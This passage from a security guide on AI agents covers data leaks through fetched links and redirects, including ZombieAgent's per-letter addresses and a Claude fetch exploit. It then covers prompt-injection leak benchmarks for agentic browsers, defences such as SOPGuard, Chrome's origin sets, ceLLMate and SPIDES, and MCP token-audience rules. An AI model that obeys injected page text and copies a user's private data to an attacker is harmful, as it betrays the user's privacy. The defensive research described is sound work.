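Rehberger proposes either keeping a copy of each response for a few minutes, so that a second request for the same page never reaches the site, or forbidding the agent from visiting the same full address twice in a session. Either remedy would garble most words sent using one page per letter, because the second L in "hello" would not arrive. Rehberger accepts that some leakage would remain, and an attack that the security company Radware had already built would get past both remedies. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes the attack. ChatGPT at that time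 refused to alter addresses and opened them only exactly as given, so Radware supplied ready-made addresses in an email. It made a separate set for each position in the text, which kept the characters in order and meant that no address had to be visited twice. For the 16-digit number, the attacker needs 160 pages instead of ten.

Limiting how many links an agent may open without asking would do more to reduce data leaks. An attacker who sees k requests among N addresses learns at most roughly k × log₂ N bits, apart from anything they can infer from timing. With three requests among 36 addresses, the attacker learns about three letters or digits. However, the agent would have to stop and ask during research that legitimately needs dozens of pages.

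Anthropic's rule for Claude's web-fetching tool had a related hole. The tool could open only addresses the user had typed, addresses Claude's search tool had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026) recounts how the researcher Ayush Paul built a site with instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by following links letter by letter. Each page offered the next set of letters, so the method worked even if no crawler or search engine had found the addresses beforehand. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the hole by removing the permission to follow links from fetched pages, which also took away an ordinary way of browsing.

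OpenAI offers a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, for people at high risk. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, it limits browsing to cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The choice of page therefore reveals nothing to an outside site. Injected text can still reach the model through a cached page, according to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*. The mode also switches off agent mode and deep research, and The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes OpenAI's warning that some risk remains through connected apps. Because of these limits, the mode suits a journalist with confidential sources better than a firm that wants an agent to fetch its invoices.

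Each of these rules protects only the programs that apply it. Rehberger found that OpenAI's earlier link check was missing from its macOS and iOS apps. Similarly, OpenClaw's repaired redirect rule was missing from some of OpenClaw's code.

### Checking every hop

For the harness, the rule that follows is to check every hop and to judge the returned content by the final address. It can apply the rule in the same function that drops credentials:

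1. Before the first request, look for private text that the model could have put into the address. Let the address through if the user typed it or an independent record contains it exactly. Otherwise, ask the user.
2. At each redirect, stop and check the new destination as if the agent were visiting it for the first time. Refuse addresses inside the firm's own network unless the task calls for them.
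3. If a hop fails, report the address and leave it unvisited.
4. Record the final address with the content, and base any decision about trust on that address.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does some of this checking. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) found that the agent's fetching tool checks the domain with an Anthropic service and automatically follows redirects within the same host. If a redirect leads to another host, the tool returns the new address to the model, which has to make a fresh request, so the new host's domain is checked too. But injected text may already have influenced the model's decision to continue, so the domain check has to be able to block the request.

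In the invoice errand, the redirect from supplier.example to files.example probably contains a long one-time permission, so no crawler will have recorded the address. A harness that applied the public-address rule strictly would interrupt the owner for every invoice. The harness can safely be more lenient here because the supplier's server built the link from only its own records and what the harness sent it. If the first request contained nothing private from the model's context, the redirect can't either. The model also doesn't choose whether to follow the redirect, so an attacker can't learn anything from that choice. A link that the model picks from a page therefore needs a stricter check than a redirect that the harness follows automatically.

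The destination still needs checking. If files.example redirected to an accounting server inside the firm that requires no password on the office network, following the redirect would let an outsider use the harness's access to that network. The owner's permission to visit supplier.example doesn't cover that. Comparing host names won't always catch this, because a public-looking name can point to a private machine. That problem falls under the protections that depend on the environment.

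The fourth step, recording the final address, keeps the harness from attributing text to the wrong site. If the harness labelled the invoice with the address it first requested, text from files.example would count as the supplier's own. With Tenable's links, an attacker's page would have counted as Bing's. The final address sets only an upper limit on trust, since other people may write on the same site. Tenable got its instructions to ChatGPT's browsing model by leaving them in the comments under a blog post. An address in the crawler's record is not proof that the content is trustworthy either, because a site can show one page to a crawler and another to an agent. Paul's site showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude.

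When an invoice arrives from files.example with a new bank account for the supplier, the harness can detect that the account number came from a host the owner never named. It should require the owner's approval before the assistant changes the supplier's payment details in the ledger.

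## Limits by origin for agents that browse the web

Some agents work inside a web browser, clicking and typing on sites where the user is already logged in. A browser with such an agent built in is called an agentic browser. Dropping credentials at a redirect does little to protect the user, because the browser sends the right cookies to every site the agent opens. The greater risk is that the agent reads something private on one site and types it into another.

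Browsers' same-origin policy keeps different sites apart by restricting scripts, so it doesn't cover agents. Several research groups and Google's Chrome team have tried to extend the policy to agents.

### The same-origin policy

The same-origin policy prevents a script in a page of one origin from reading the data of a page of another. The browser labels each page's scripts and data with the page's origin, and lets a script read another page's data only if their labels match. The table shows which other pages' scripts could read the data of a page at `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html`, an example from *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

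| Page whose script asks | What differs | Access |
|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | File name only | Allowed |
| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | Scheme, and so the port | Refused |
| `http://example.com/dir/page.html` | Host name | Refused |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/dir/page.html` | Port | Refused |

The same-origin policy prevents a dubious site open in one tab from reading the balance on a bank's page in another. It doesn't stop the user from copying an account number from the bank's page into any form, but a user who does this has seen both pages and decided to do it.

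### How an agent carries data past the policy

An agent can do the same copying without anyone making that decision. An agentic browser keeps a history of the user's instructions, the pages the agent has seen and its replies, and the model draws on this history at each step. An account number that the agent read at the bank is still available when it writes a comment on Reddit an hour later. The browser receives the comment as typed text, as it would from the user, and never compares the two origins because no script on Reddit has asked for the bank's data.

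An attacker can exploit this by leaving an instruction on the page where the agent is about to write. If the model follows the instruction, the effect is the same as that of a malicious script, but the same-origin policy doesn't apply to the instruction.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure how often this happens. They paired ten categories of source page, such as banking, email and pharmacy accounts, with five sinks: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages were imitations generated by GPT-5.4. In each run, the agent first did a harmless task involving private information on the source page, then another harmless task on the sink, such as replying to a comment. The researchers had planted an instruction on the sink telling the agent to write the private information there. They counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the information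 requested, so they excluded partial leaks.

The researchers tested five agentic browsers and six models on all 50 pairings. They ran the three open-source browsers, VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS, 100 times per pairing with each of three models. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are closed products that had to be operated by hand, so the researchers ran them three times per pairing with each model.

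The next table gives the share of runs in which BrowserOS leaked when it used GPT-5.4, one of the more resistant combinations. The researchers wrote the simple attack's instructions by hand. For the optimised attack, a second model repeatedly rewrote the instruction and kept the versions that came closest to working.

| Source and sink | Simple attack | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy to Reddit | 0.05 | 0.31 |
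| Airline to Reddit | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Banking to Reddit | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Banking to GitHub | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Banking to Google Forms | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The lowest rate for any open-source browser was 0.03, for the same browser and model with the simple attack, from a human-resources portal to Reddit. Google Forms probably did so badly because the user had asked the agent to fill in a form, so a demand for private details looked like another question on it. BrowserOS's system prompt already includes a warning about prompt injection, which may explain why it leaked less than the older SeeAct, but the warning didn't prevent the leaks.

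Three runs per pairing are too few to judge the closed browsers on any single pairing. For example, Atlas leaked in none of its three runs from airline pages to GitHub, but an agent that leaked half the time would get the same result one time in eight. The pooled count is more informative. Atlas leaked in 99 of 150 runs across all 50 pairings.

These rates apply once an attacker's text is already on a page where the user has asked the agent to write, so they don't measure how often users lose data in practice. When Wang and colleagues removed the injected text and let the agent visit the same pages one after the other, they saw no violations.

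### Private pages inside a frame

Agents did leak private data without an attacker in one arrangement. A web page can display another site's page in a frame. Wang and colleagues framed a private page inside the sink page and had the user ask the agent to summarise the whole page in a text box on the sink page. BrowserOS copied the private data into the text box in every run, with all three models and all nine pairings they tried. The agent was doing roughly what the user had asked, but a user may not realise that part of the page comes from another site, or that the site around the frame will be able to read the summary.

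Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) point out in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that a malicious page can steal from a private page in a frame only if the private site allows other sites to frame it and the browser still sends the site's cookies when it appears there. Many sensitive sites would not allow the framing. But a malicious advertisement in a frame can also steal from the page around it, and that attack doesn't require the private site to allow anything unusual.

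Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026 to see which of them read framed pages. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Comet, and Atlas in Agent Mode read frames from other origins. Brave's Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI mode, and Atlas outside Agent Mode read no frames, even from the same origin. The researchers carried out a complete cross-origin theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. They found the conditions for such a theft in the other three browsers that read frames, but did not carry one out. They conclude that in all four, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection.

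### SOPGuard and what it leaves to the user

Wang and colleagues propose a defence called SOPGuard, which labels what the agent remembers in the way a browser labels pages. They built it into BrowserOS, where it works as follows:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a separate database together with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items went into it. The result gets the origins of all those items.
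3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard looks up the text's origins. If any of them differs from the page's own origin, it holds the action.
4. A pop-up warns the user that data from one origin is about to go to another, and the user approves or denies it.

An average of figures from a bank and an employer carries both origins, so SOPGuard would hold it even if the agent tried to write it back to the bank's own site.

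The violation rate in SOPBench fell to 0.00 with SOPGuard on, for both the injected instructions and the frames. BrowserOS completed about as many tasks as before on three general benchmarks and on 100 harmless cross-site tasks. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer on average, and the extra model calls cost money.

The second step is the weakest because it relies on the model's own account of what it used. Giving every new text the origins of all the pages in the history would avoid this, but an agent that had visited the bank's site earlier would then trigger a warning whenever it wrote anything anywhere else. Wang and colleagues instead measured how well the model's labels matched those of human annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 with up to ten origins, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower.

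If the model wrongly leaves out the bank's origin, SOPGuard lets the text through. The researchers tried to cause this mistake with injected text that told the model to attribute everything to the sink page. Across 100 test cases, their hand-written attempts hardly raised the violation rate. Optimised attempts raised it slightly and needed many more tries. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

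SOPGuard also leaves the hardest judgment to the user. It can detect that text from a shop is about to go to Discord, but not whether the user wants to send a friend the shipping address or an attacker has asked for it. Both cases produce the same pop-up, which names the origins. That may not be enough for the user to decide, since they have just asked the agent to write on that page. OpenAI's warning for unknown links is better here because it shows the information itself. A filter that recognises injected text would spare the user some of these decisions, but none of the five that Wang and colleagues tested had both few misses and few false alarms.

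### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's approach limits which sites the agent can use during a task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists of origins that Chrome should keep for each session. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome doesn't show the model frames from any other origin. Data the agent has read can go only to read-writable origins.

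The model that plans the agent's next step proposes origins to add to the lists, and a gate checks whether each one is relevant to the user's task before it is added. The gate never receives the content of web pages, so text on a page can't reach it directly. Chrome applies the same principle to individual actions. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives a description of each proposed action but not the page, and blocks actions that don't serve the user's goal.

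When Chrome's planning model tries to open a new origin, a variant of the critic first checks that the origin is relevant. If the model wrote the address, ordinary code also requires it to be a known, public one, much like OpenAI's rule for links. When a page sends the browser to a new origin, the same critic checks the destination. Without this check, an attacker could bypass the planning model by having a page forward the agent to a site where the user is logged in.

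A gate that doesn't read page content also has less information for its decision. In the invoice errand, the owner named supplier.example, and only the supplier's page shows that its invoices are on files.example. The gate can't reliably determine from the task and the new address alone whether the two belong together. A strict gate therefore blocks ordinary errands, while a lenient one lets an attacker through with just a plausible host name. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance, or how well its method resists malicious input.

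The lists also don't control what passes between two approved sites. If a user has the agent check a bank balance and then post on Reddit in the same session, the agent can read from the bank and write to Reddit, so the design permits the flow that SOPBench tests. Chrome then depends on the critic and the user. According to Parker, the agent asks for confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password, which is never exposed to the model. It also tries to pause before purchases, messages and other consequential steps.

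As far as its public statements show, Google has implemented only part of this design. Parker wrote in December 2025 that the first version tracked only the read-writable list. Google launched the agent, called auto browse, in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini read frames from other origins, which is consistent with a version that had no read-only list, but the gate might instead have classified their test frames as relevant. In *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026), Berschadski again described the agent as limited to origins relevant to the task but did not mention a separate read-only list.

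In the source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, the general check on moves between origins is on by default, and so is the prompt before sensitive sites. The check that confirms each move to a new origin is off by default. According to comments in the code, Chrome can ask either Google's server or the user for this confirmation, and a trial mode logs the server's answer without acting on it. Another setting, which is on by default, lets a request from one of the agent's tools add a new origin implicitly. Google can override these defaults for Chrome's users, so the code shows which checks exist but not which ones are on for a given user.

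Even a complete version would trust some text too much, because a text's origin doesn't always show who wrote it. Sites load scripts from advertisers and other companies, and when one of these scripts writes text into the page, the browser treats the text as the site's own. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, checked the browser's attributions on 1,270 real web pages against a record of which script had created each element. The browser attributed 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site. Chrome hides unrelated frames from its agent, but it wouldn't hide this text, and SOPGuard would mislabel it.

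Iqbal's own system, INTACT, records which script wrote each element and shows the model one element at a time, so an advertisement can't influence a decision about the checkout button. On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past the model that plans the steps, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary design. Those that got past could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

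### Checking requests instead of clicks

Origin lists are coarse because permission to write on a site covers everything the user can do there. An agent allowed to comment on a GitLab project can also delete it. A finer rule is hard to state in terms of clicks, since a click at a given point on the screen can open a message or delete it, depending on the page. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *CELLMATE* by checking the HTTP requests that the clicks produce. A POST to GitLab's address for security keys adds a key to the account, whichever buttons the agent clicked to send it.

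The ceLLMate system needs each website to publish an "agent sitemap" that lists its security-relevant requests and their meanings. The site's developers or another trusted party also write a set of ready-made policies, such as permission to view the shopping cart or to place an order below a chosen amount. A language model reads the user's request, but no web pages, and picks the sites and the fewest policies that the task needs. The user confirms the selection, which stays fixed for the whole task. The system blocks requests to unrelated sites by default.

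Meng and colleagues tested whether models could pick the right policies for 209 shopping, travel and software-project tasks. All three models chose correctly more than 94% of the time in every category, but did somewhat worse at filling in details such as spending limits. To test the blocking, the researchers wrote scripts that carried out 12 attacks on GitLab directly, as if an attacker already fully controlled the agent, and ceLLMate stopped all 12. Pages took 7.25% longer to load with 100 sitemap entries and 15% longer with 300.

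All 12 attacks involved actions that the policies for the user's task didn't include, such as creating an access token when the task was to comment on an issue. The test therefore shows that the system blocks actions outside the policies, but it doesn't cover misuse of permitted actions. The system doesn't track where data came from, so an agent allowed to comment on an issue could put the user's private address in the comment. The leaks in SOPBench happen this way, through comments or forms that the user asked the agent to write.

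A limit can also miss repeated actions. In ceLLMate's example, a rule allows checkout below $50, but an agent could satisfy it twice with two $49 carts, so the system can also count requests. A drawback is that users have to name the site they mean. ceLLMate refuses "purchase a coffee maker" because the request doesn't specify a shop.

### Private and public text on the same site

The designs that compare origins also miss attacks that move data within a single origin. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a fictional social network. An attacker sends the user a direct message with an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile. The address and the profile are on the same site, so SOPGuard detects no difference in origin. In 25 runs it never asked for approval, and the address became public every time.

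The researchers also show the opposite error. In another task, the agent had to check a discount on a pair of speakers by looking up the regular price on a shopping search engine. This requires carrying the product's name from one site to the other, which is harmless, but SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs.

SPIDES uses two labels on each part of a page instead of comparing origins. One label records whether the text is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. The website's operator writes these labels into the page's code. For example, a shop might mark customer reviews as untrusted and a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust to label their pages. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

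The harness also keeps a pair of labels for everything the model has read so far. At the start of a task, these are "trusted" and "readable by everyone". If new text would make either label stricter, the harness shows the model a placeholder instead. A second model without tools can process the hidden text, for instance to summarise it, but its output stays hidden too. If the first model needs the text itself, it can request it, and the harness then updates the labels. One piece of untrusted text makes the whole history untrusted. The set of permitted readers, R, becomes R ∩ R′, where R′ is the set for the newly revealed text. The labels never loosen during the task.

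What the agent may do depends on these labels:

- On a trusted site, where the user may be logged in, the agent can click, submit forms or open pages without asking only if nothing untrusted has entered its history or the input it is sending.
- On other sites, and when it types without submitting, the agent can proceed if that condition holds or if the site receiving the data is among the permitted readers.
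- In all other cases, the user has to approve the action. The agent can never run its own code in the page.

In the social-network example, the malicious message makes the history untrusted. The agent can still type the recovery address into the profile form, because the site is allowed to read the address, but the agent can't press "Save changes" without approval. SPIDES prevented the disclosure in all 25 runs.

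Zverev and colleagues compared the defences on MicroNet, a closed set of 28 fictional websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. To test the worst case, the software replaced the model's choice with the attacker's preferred actions whenever an injected instruction reached the model. None of the attacks succeeded against SPIDES with any of five models, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard. This is consistent with SOPGuard's rate of 0.00 in SOPBench, which contains only leaks between sites. Nearly half of the MicroNet attacks stay within one site, and half aim at an unwanted action, such as a purchase, instead of a leak.

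The guarantee depends on the labels being right. If a site labels a review as trusted, the reviewer could steer the agent. Websites don't currently supply these labels, though Zverev and colleagues compare adding them to adding accessibility information, which many sites already do. SPIDES also assumes that the user has accounts only on the sites they have listed as trusted. If the user forgets to list their bank, SPIDES treats their balance as public.

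### Permissions that shrink after reading

SPIDES applies a milder version of the rule of thumb that David C passed on, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The agent keeps its access after reading something, but more of its actions need approval, and what it has read determines which ones. Agent Origin Sets don't work this way. Parker describes how origins join the lists but doesn't describe any rule that removes one after the agent has read something private.

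Suppose the owner runs the invoice errand in a browser with SPIDES, and ledger.example is on the list of trusted sites. The assistant first looks up the firm's balance, which only the owner and ledger.example may read. It can still send the balance to any other site without asking, because no outsider has yet influenced it and the design assumes its choices reflect the owner's request. Then it reads the invoice on files.example, which isn't on the list. Now it needs approval even to open format.example, since the web request could leak the balance. It also needs approval to press "Save" in the ledger. If it had never looked at the balance, it could open format.example freely but would still need approval to save.

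An agent will therefore need fewer approvals if it looks up everything it needs on trusted sites before opening a stranger's page, instead of going back and forth. It will also need fewer if it leaves the stranger's text hidden when it doesn't have to read it.

In MicroNet, 22 of the 56 ordinary tasks need data to move between sites. The agent completed 67.1% to 86.1% of all tasks with SPIDES, depending on the model. When the published results for different kinds of task are combined, GPT-5.6 Terra completed about 88% without any defence and 77% with SPIDES, the largest drop among the five models. With Claude Opus 5.5, the agent did better with SPIDES than without it, because hiding passwords and phishing messages from the main model avoided some refusals by the provider's safety filters. SPIDES roughly doubled the estimated model fees, from $0.17–$0.66 per task to $0.37–$1.42.

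SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. SOPGuard needs fewer because it does not check anything that happens within one site. Zverev and colleagues also compared the defences after adding approvals to the others until they protected as well as SPIDES. In that comparison, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard with every model when the user would grant at most eight approvals per task.

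All these figures assume a user who always tells a safe request from a dangerous one. Real users don't always, so it matters when the agent asks for approval. Under SOPGuard, the number of approvals grows with how often the agent writes text from one site into another, so an agent that types a product's name into twenty shops' search boxes could produce twenty pop-ups. Under SPIDES, the same agent can search shops that aren't on the user's list without asking, since a product's name is public. It has to ask when it returns to a site where the user has an account and tries to save its notes or place an order. The bookkeeping assistant therefore has to ask before saving an invoice it has read, including the many from suppliers whose bank details haven't changed.

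## Access tokens that work at only one tool server

When an agent reaches a tool through MCP, the token that the harness attaches to each request mostly determines what the agent can do there, since there are no pages or clicks for a browser to check. In the invoice errand, the assistant needs a token for the formatting tool at format.example. The owner knows little about the company that runs the tool, so the token should not work at any other service, even if that company tries to use it there.

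### Getting a token for the formatting tool

The steps below follow the July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, which sets rules for tool servers that an agent reaches over HTTP.

1. The harness sends format.example a request without a token. The server replies with status 401, meaning "unauthorized", and should list the scopes that the request needs.
2. The harness finds out which authorization server format.example uses, here login.example. (The next section covers how it does this and how an attacker can interfere.)
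3. The harness opens login.example's sign-in page in the owner's browser. The request includes a parameter called `resource`, which contains the tool server's address.
4. The owner signs in and approves the request, and login.example sends a short-lived code back to the harness.
5. The harness trades the code for an access token, naming the tool server a second time.
6. The harness attaches the token to every request to format.example. The server must check that login.example issued the token for it and must refuse any other token.

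The `resource` parameter comes from an internet standard, *RFC 8707* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig). *RFC 8707* explains that a scope usually describes what an application may do but not where. A scope called `channels:read`, for example, could apply at several services. When the client uses the `resource` parameter to identify the service where it will use the token, the authorization server can write that service into the token as its audience.

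Many authorization servers issue tokens as JSON Web Tokens, which are short signed records. Decoded, the assistant's token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "owner@firm.example",
  "client_id": "bookkeeping-assistant",
  "aud": "https://format.example/mcp",
  "scope": "invoices:format layouts:read",
  "exp": 1796119200
}
```

The fields give the issuer, the user, the application, the audience, the scopes and the expiry time. The expiry time is in seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is 10:00 UTC on December 1, 2026. If someone at format.example sends this token to ledger.example, the ledger finds another service's address in `aud` and refuses the request. Nobody can edit the address without invalidating the signature.

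The audience does nothing against a thief who uses the token at the right server, for example after a careless redirect has leaked it.

A client can also request one token for several services, but Campbell and colleagues discourage this. Any service that receives such a token can use it at the others, and each scope in it applies at every service that recognises that scope. If one token covered both format.example and ledger.example, the formatting company could use it to access the ledger. A client can get separate tokens without making the user sign in for each one. In the standard's example, a user approves access to a calendar and a contacts service together, and the application then collects one token for each. It gets the second with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. The refresh token still covers both services, so the harness has to guard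 it more carefully than either access token.

### When the audience is missing or wrong

MCP requires the harness to send the `resource` parameter whether or not the authorization server supports it, but RFC 8707 only recommends that the authorization server restrict the token to the resource named. According to the Internet Engineering Task Force draft *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025), some authorization servers may ignore the parameter and issue a token without that restriction. The client has no standard way to detect this from the reply. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) proposes that the reply name the service for which the token is valid.

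Until authorization servers do that, the harness depends on the tool server to refuse any token that doesn't name that server. If the tool server skips this check, it accepts the token, and so may any other service that trusts login.example and skips the check.

Strict checks also block legitimate requests when two parties write the same audience differently. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists audience mismatches among the faults developers reported in real projects, and describes one server that rejected requests because a field in the token didn't match. To avoid this sort of problem, the MCP specification recommends that clients omit the trailing slash from a server's address, since `https://format.example` and `https://format.example/` are different strings.

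### Why a tool server must not forward the token

Suppose the firm keeps its invoice layout in a storage service at templates.example, and the formatting tool has to fetch it. The tool's programmer would find it easiest to have the tool send templates.example the token it received from the assistant. This is token passthrough, which Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defines as accepting a client's token without checking that the token was meant for the tool server, then passing it on to the next service.

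Passthrough works only if one of the two services neglects its audience check. Either format.example accepts a token issued for templates.example, or templates.example accepts one issued for format.example. Several other protections fail as a result:

- templates.example may limit the number of requests or monitor traffic according to who is supposed to hold the token. Those controls no longer apply to the party they were written for.
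- Its logs attribute the request to the wrong sender. If the formatting company misuses the layout, an investigator sees a request that seems to come from the assistant.
- A thief with a stolen token can send requests through format.example. If several services accept the same token, breaking into one of them opens the rest.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids tool servers to "accept or transit any other tokens" than those meant for them. Under its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a tool server that calls another service acts as a client and uses a separate token issued by that service's authorization server.

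The rule doesn't specify how to get the separate token. The software developer peteski22 (2025) complained that MCP banned passthrough without providing a standard alternative, and that even official implementations couldn't follow the advice. A common solution is to give the tool server an API key for the service behind it (Stack Overflow, 2026). If format.example uses one key for all its customers, templates.example can't tell them apart, and the formatting tool becomes a confused deputy with access to every customer's layouts.

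A second sign-in avoids the shared key. The tool server sends the owner to templates.example's own authorization server and stores the token it gets back. The tool server must also record whose token it is. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), many MCP servers authorize once and store the result without linking it to the caller. A second agent that connects to such a server may act with the first user's access.

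### Trading the token for a narrower one

If login.example also issues tokens for templates.example, the formatting tool can get its token without another sign-in. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, specify this procedure, called token exchange:

1. format.example checks the assistant's token as usual.
2. It sends that token to login.example, along with its own credentials, the address of templates.example and the scope it wants.
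3. login.example checks all of these against its policy and issues a new token.
4. format.example uses the new token at templates.example, which finds its own address in the audience.

Without the credentials in the second step, anyone who stole the assistant's token could trade it for tokens to other services. The table shows the new token beside the one the assistant sent, assuming the exchange happens at 09:05.

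| Field | Token for format.example | Token for templates.example |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | `https://format.example/mcp` | `https://templates.example` |
| User | owner@firm.example | owner@firm.example |
| Who is acting | bookkeeping-assistant | format.example, and before it bookkeeping-assistant |
| Scope | `invoices:format layouts:read` | `layouts:read` |
| Expiry | 10:00 | 09:06 |

The new token has a field called `act`, short for actor, that lists who acts for whom. The outermost entry is the party now using the token, and earlier parties are nested inside it. templates.example may consider format.example when deciding whether to allow the request, but the standard forbids it to consider the earlier parties, which are listed only for the record. An authorization server can leave out `act`, but then the request looks as if it came directly from the owner. This brings back the accountability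 problem of passthrough, though the new token can still have a narrower audience and scope.

The standard doesn't guarantee the narrowing in the last two rows. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that a client can request and get more scope than an earlier party in the chain held. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about `act`, which records a chain of delegation without reducing anything along it. In both exchanges decoded in the standard's appendix, the new token has the same scopes as the old one and expires at least 50 minutes later. To make exchange safe for this purpose, whoever runs login.example therefore has to require that the new token's scopes be a subset of the old token's and that it expire no later.

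The authorization server can also be misconfigured. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a company where agents trade their users' tokens for ones that work at a shared gateway to its tools. The most common mistake there is to have the server check that the user's token names the gateway. The server should check that the token names the agent, because only the new token is meant for the gateway.

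Exchange also leaves the first token valid, and cancelling the first doesn't normally cancel the second. If the owner withdraws permission at 09:05:30, format.example can still fetch the layout for another 30 seconds. A short expiry limits this delay but requires more exchanges, and each one needs an authorization server that is online. *HDP* (2026) points out this dependence and proposes a record of delegation that services can verify offline. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) considers exchange suitable for systems with a central authority. For looser networks, it describes tokens that the holder can narrow without help, which a later section covers.

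MCP's core authorization rules don't rely on RFC 8693. A tool server can use it if the authorization server offers it, but an agent's developer can't assume that a given tool server does.

### Starting with few scopes

Under MCP's guidance, an application should request a small set of scopes at the first sign-in and add others as needed, rather than request every scope it might ever need. Suppose the owner later asks the assistant to change the firm's layout. format.example rejects the request with status 403 and an error that names the missing scope, `layouts:write`. The harness asks login.example for a new token with the old scopes and the new one, the owner approves, and the harness repeats the request. If the request still fails, the harness should give up after a few attempts.

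A token stolen before this point could read the layout but not change it. The approval request also lets the owner see which permission is being requested, and an owner who asked only for an invoice to be formatted has good reason to refuse `layouts:write`.

Requesting scopes gradually interrupts the user more often. To reduce the interruptions, MCP's guidance recommends that servers ask for related scopes that are commonly used together, even if the current request doesn't need them all. If a server's first reply names no scopes, the harness is supposed to request every scope the server has published, on the assumption that a general-purpose client can't judge which ones it needs and the user can choose on the consent page. A server that publishes its full list and names no scopes therefore gets the broad token that the gradual method was meant to avoid. The guidance lists publishing every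 scope as a common mistake.

The scopes also accumulate. When the harness requests a new token, it should include every scope it requested earlier so that other tasks keep working. Nothing in the procedure removes `layouts:write` after the assistant has saved the layout. The harness could then discard the wider token and go back to a narrow one, since MCP servers are expected to accept tokens with reduced scopes, but the owner would have to approve the next change again.

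### Tying the token to a key

All the tokens so far are bearer tokens. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies a way to issue tokens that a thief can't use, called DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"). The client creates a pair of keys, one private and one public, and proves to the authorization server that it holds the private key. The server then ties the token to the public key.

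From then on, the client must sign a new proof for every request. The proof covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token (a short fingerprint computed from it). The receiving service checks the signature and confirms that the address matches its own and that the key matches the one in the token.

With DPoP, a second host that receives a leaked token through a redirect can't use the token later because it can't sign new proofs. Passthrough also fails, since templates.example would reject a proof made for format.example's address.

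Fett and colleagues think that key-bound tokens are more robust than audience limits, which they call "prohibitively cumbersome for many deployments". Audience limits are easier to use in MCP because the harness already knows the address of the server it is contacting. Both methods rely on the receiving service to carry out the check. DPoP, the key-bound method, also requires the client to store a key safely and sign every request, and the authorization server to support the method. MCP's core rules still specify bearer tokens and don't list RFC 9449, the DPoP standard.

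A proof doesn't cover the request body, so it doesn't show that the payment details there are the ones the owner intended. Malicious code running inside the client can use the key to sign proofs for any request. Prompt injection can succeed even without such code, because the harness signs a request caused by injected text like any other.

### How MCP's rules tightened

MCP began as a way to connect AI applications to programs on the same computer, where a sign-in procedure seemed less urgent. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the rules through the first four versions in the table. The last row is based on the July 2026 text.

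| Version | Change for remote servers |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 becomes the framework, with a one-time secret (PKCE) that stops a thief from redeeming a stolen sign-in code |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server they want to reach, and servers must check the audience |
| November 2025 | Clients should preferably identify themselves by a published document instead of registering with each authorization server |
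| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server a sign-in reply came from, if the reply names one; automatic registration is deprecated |

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 version also clarifies that a client's credentials belong to the authorization server that issued them and that the client shouldn't reuse them at another. Like the November 2025 version, it keeps authorization optional, so the strict rules on audiences and passthrough apply only to servers that support it.

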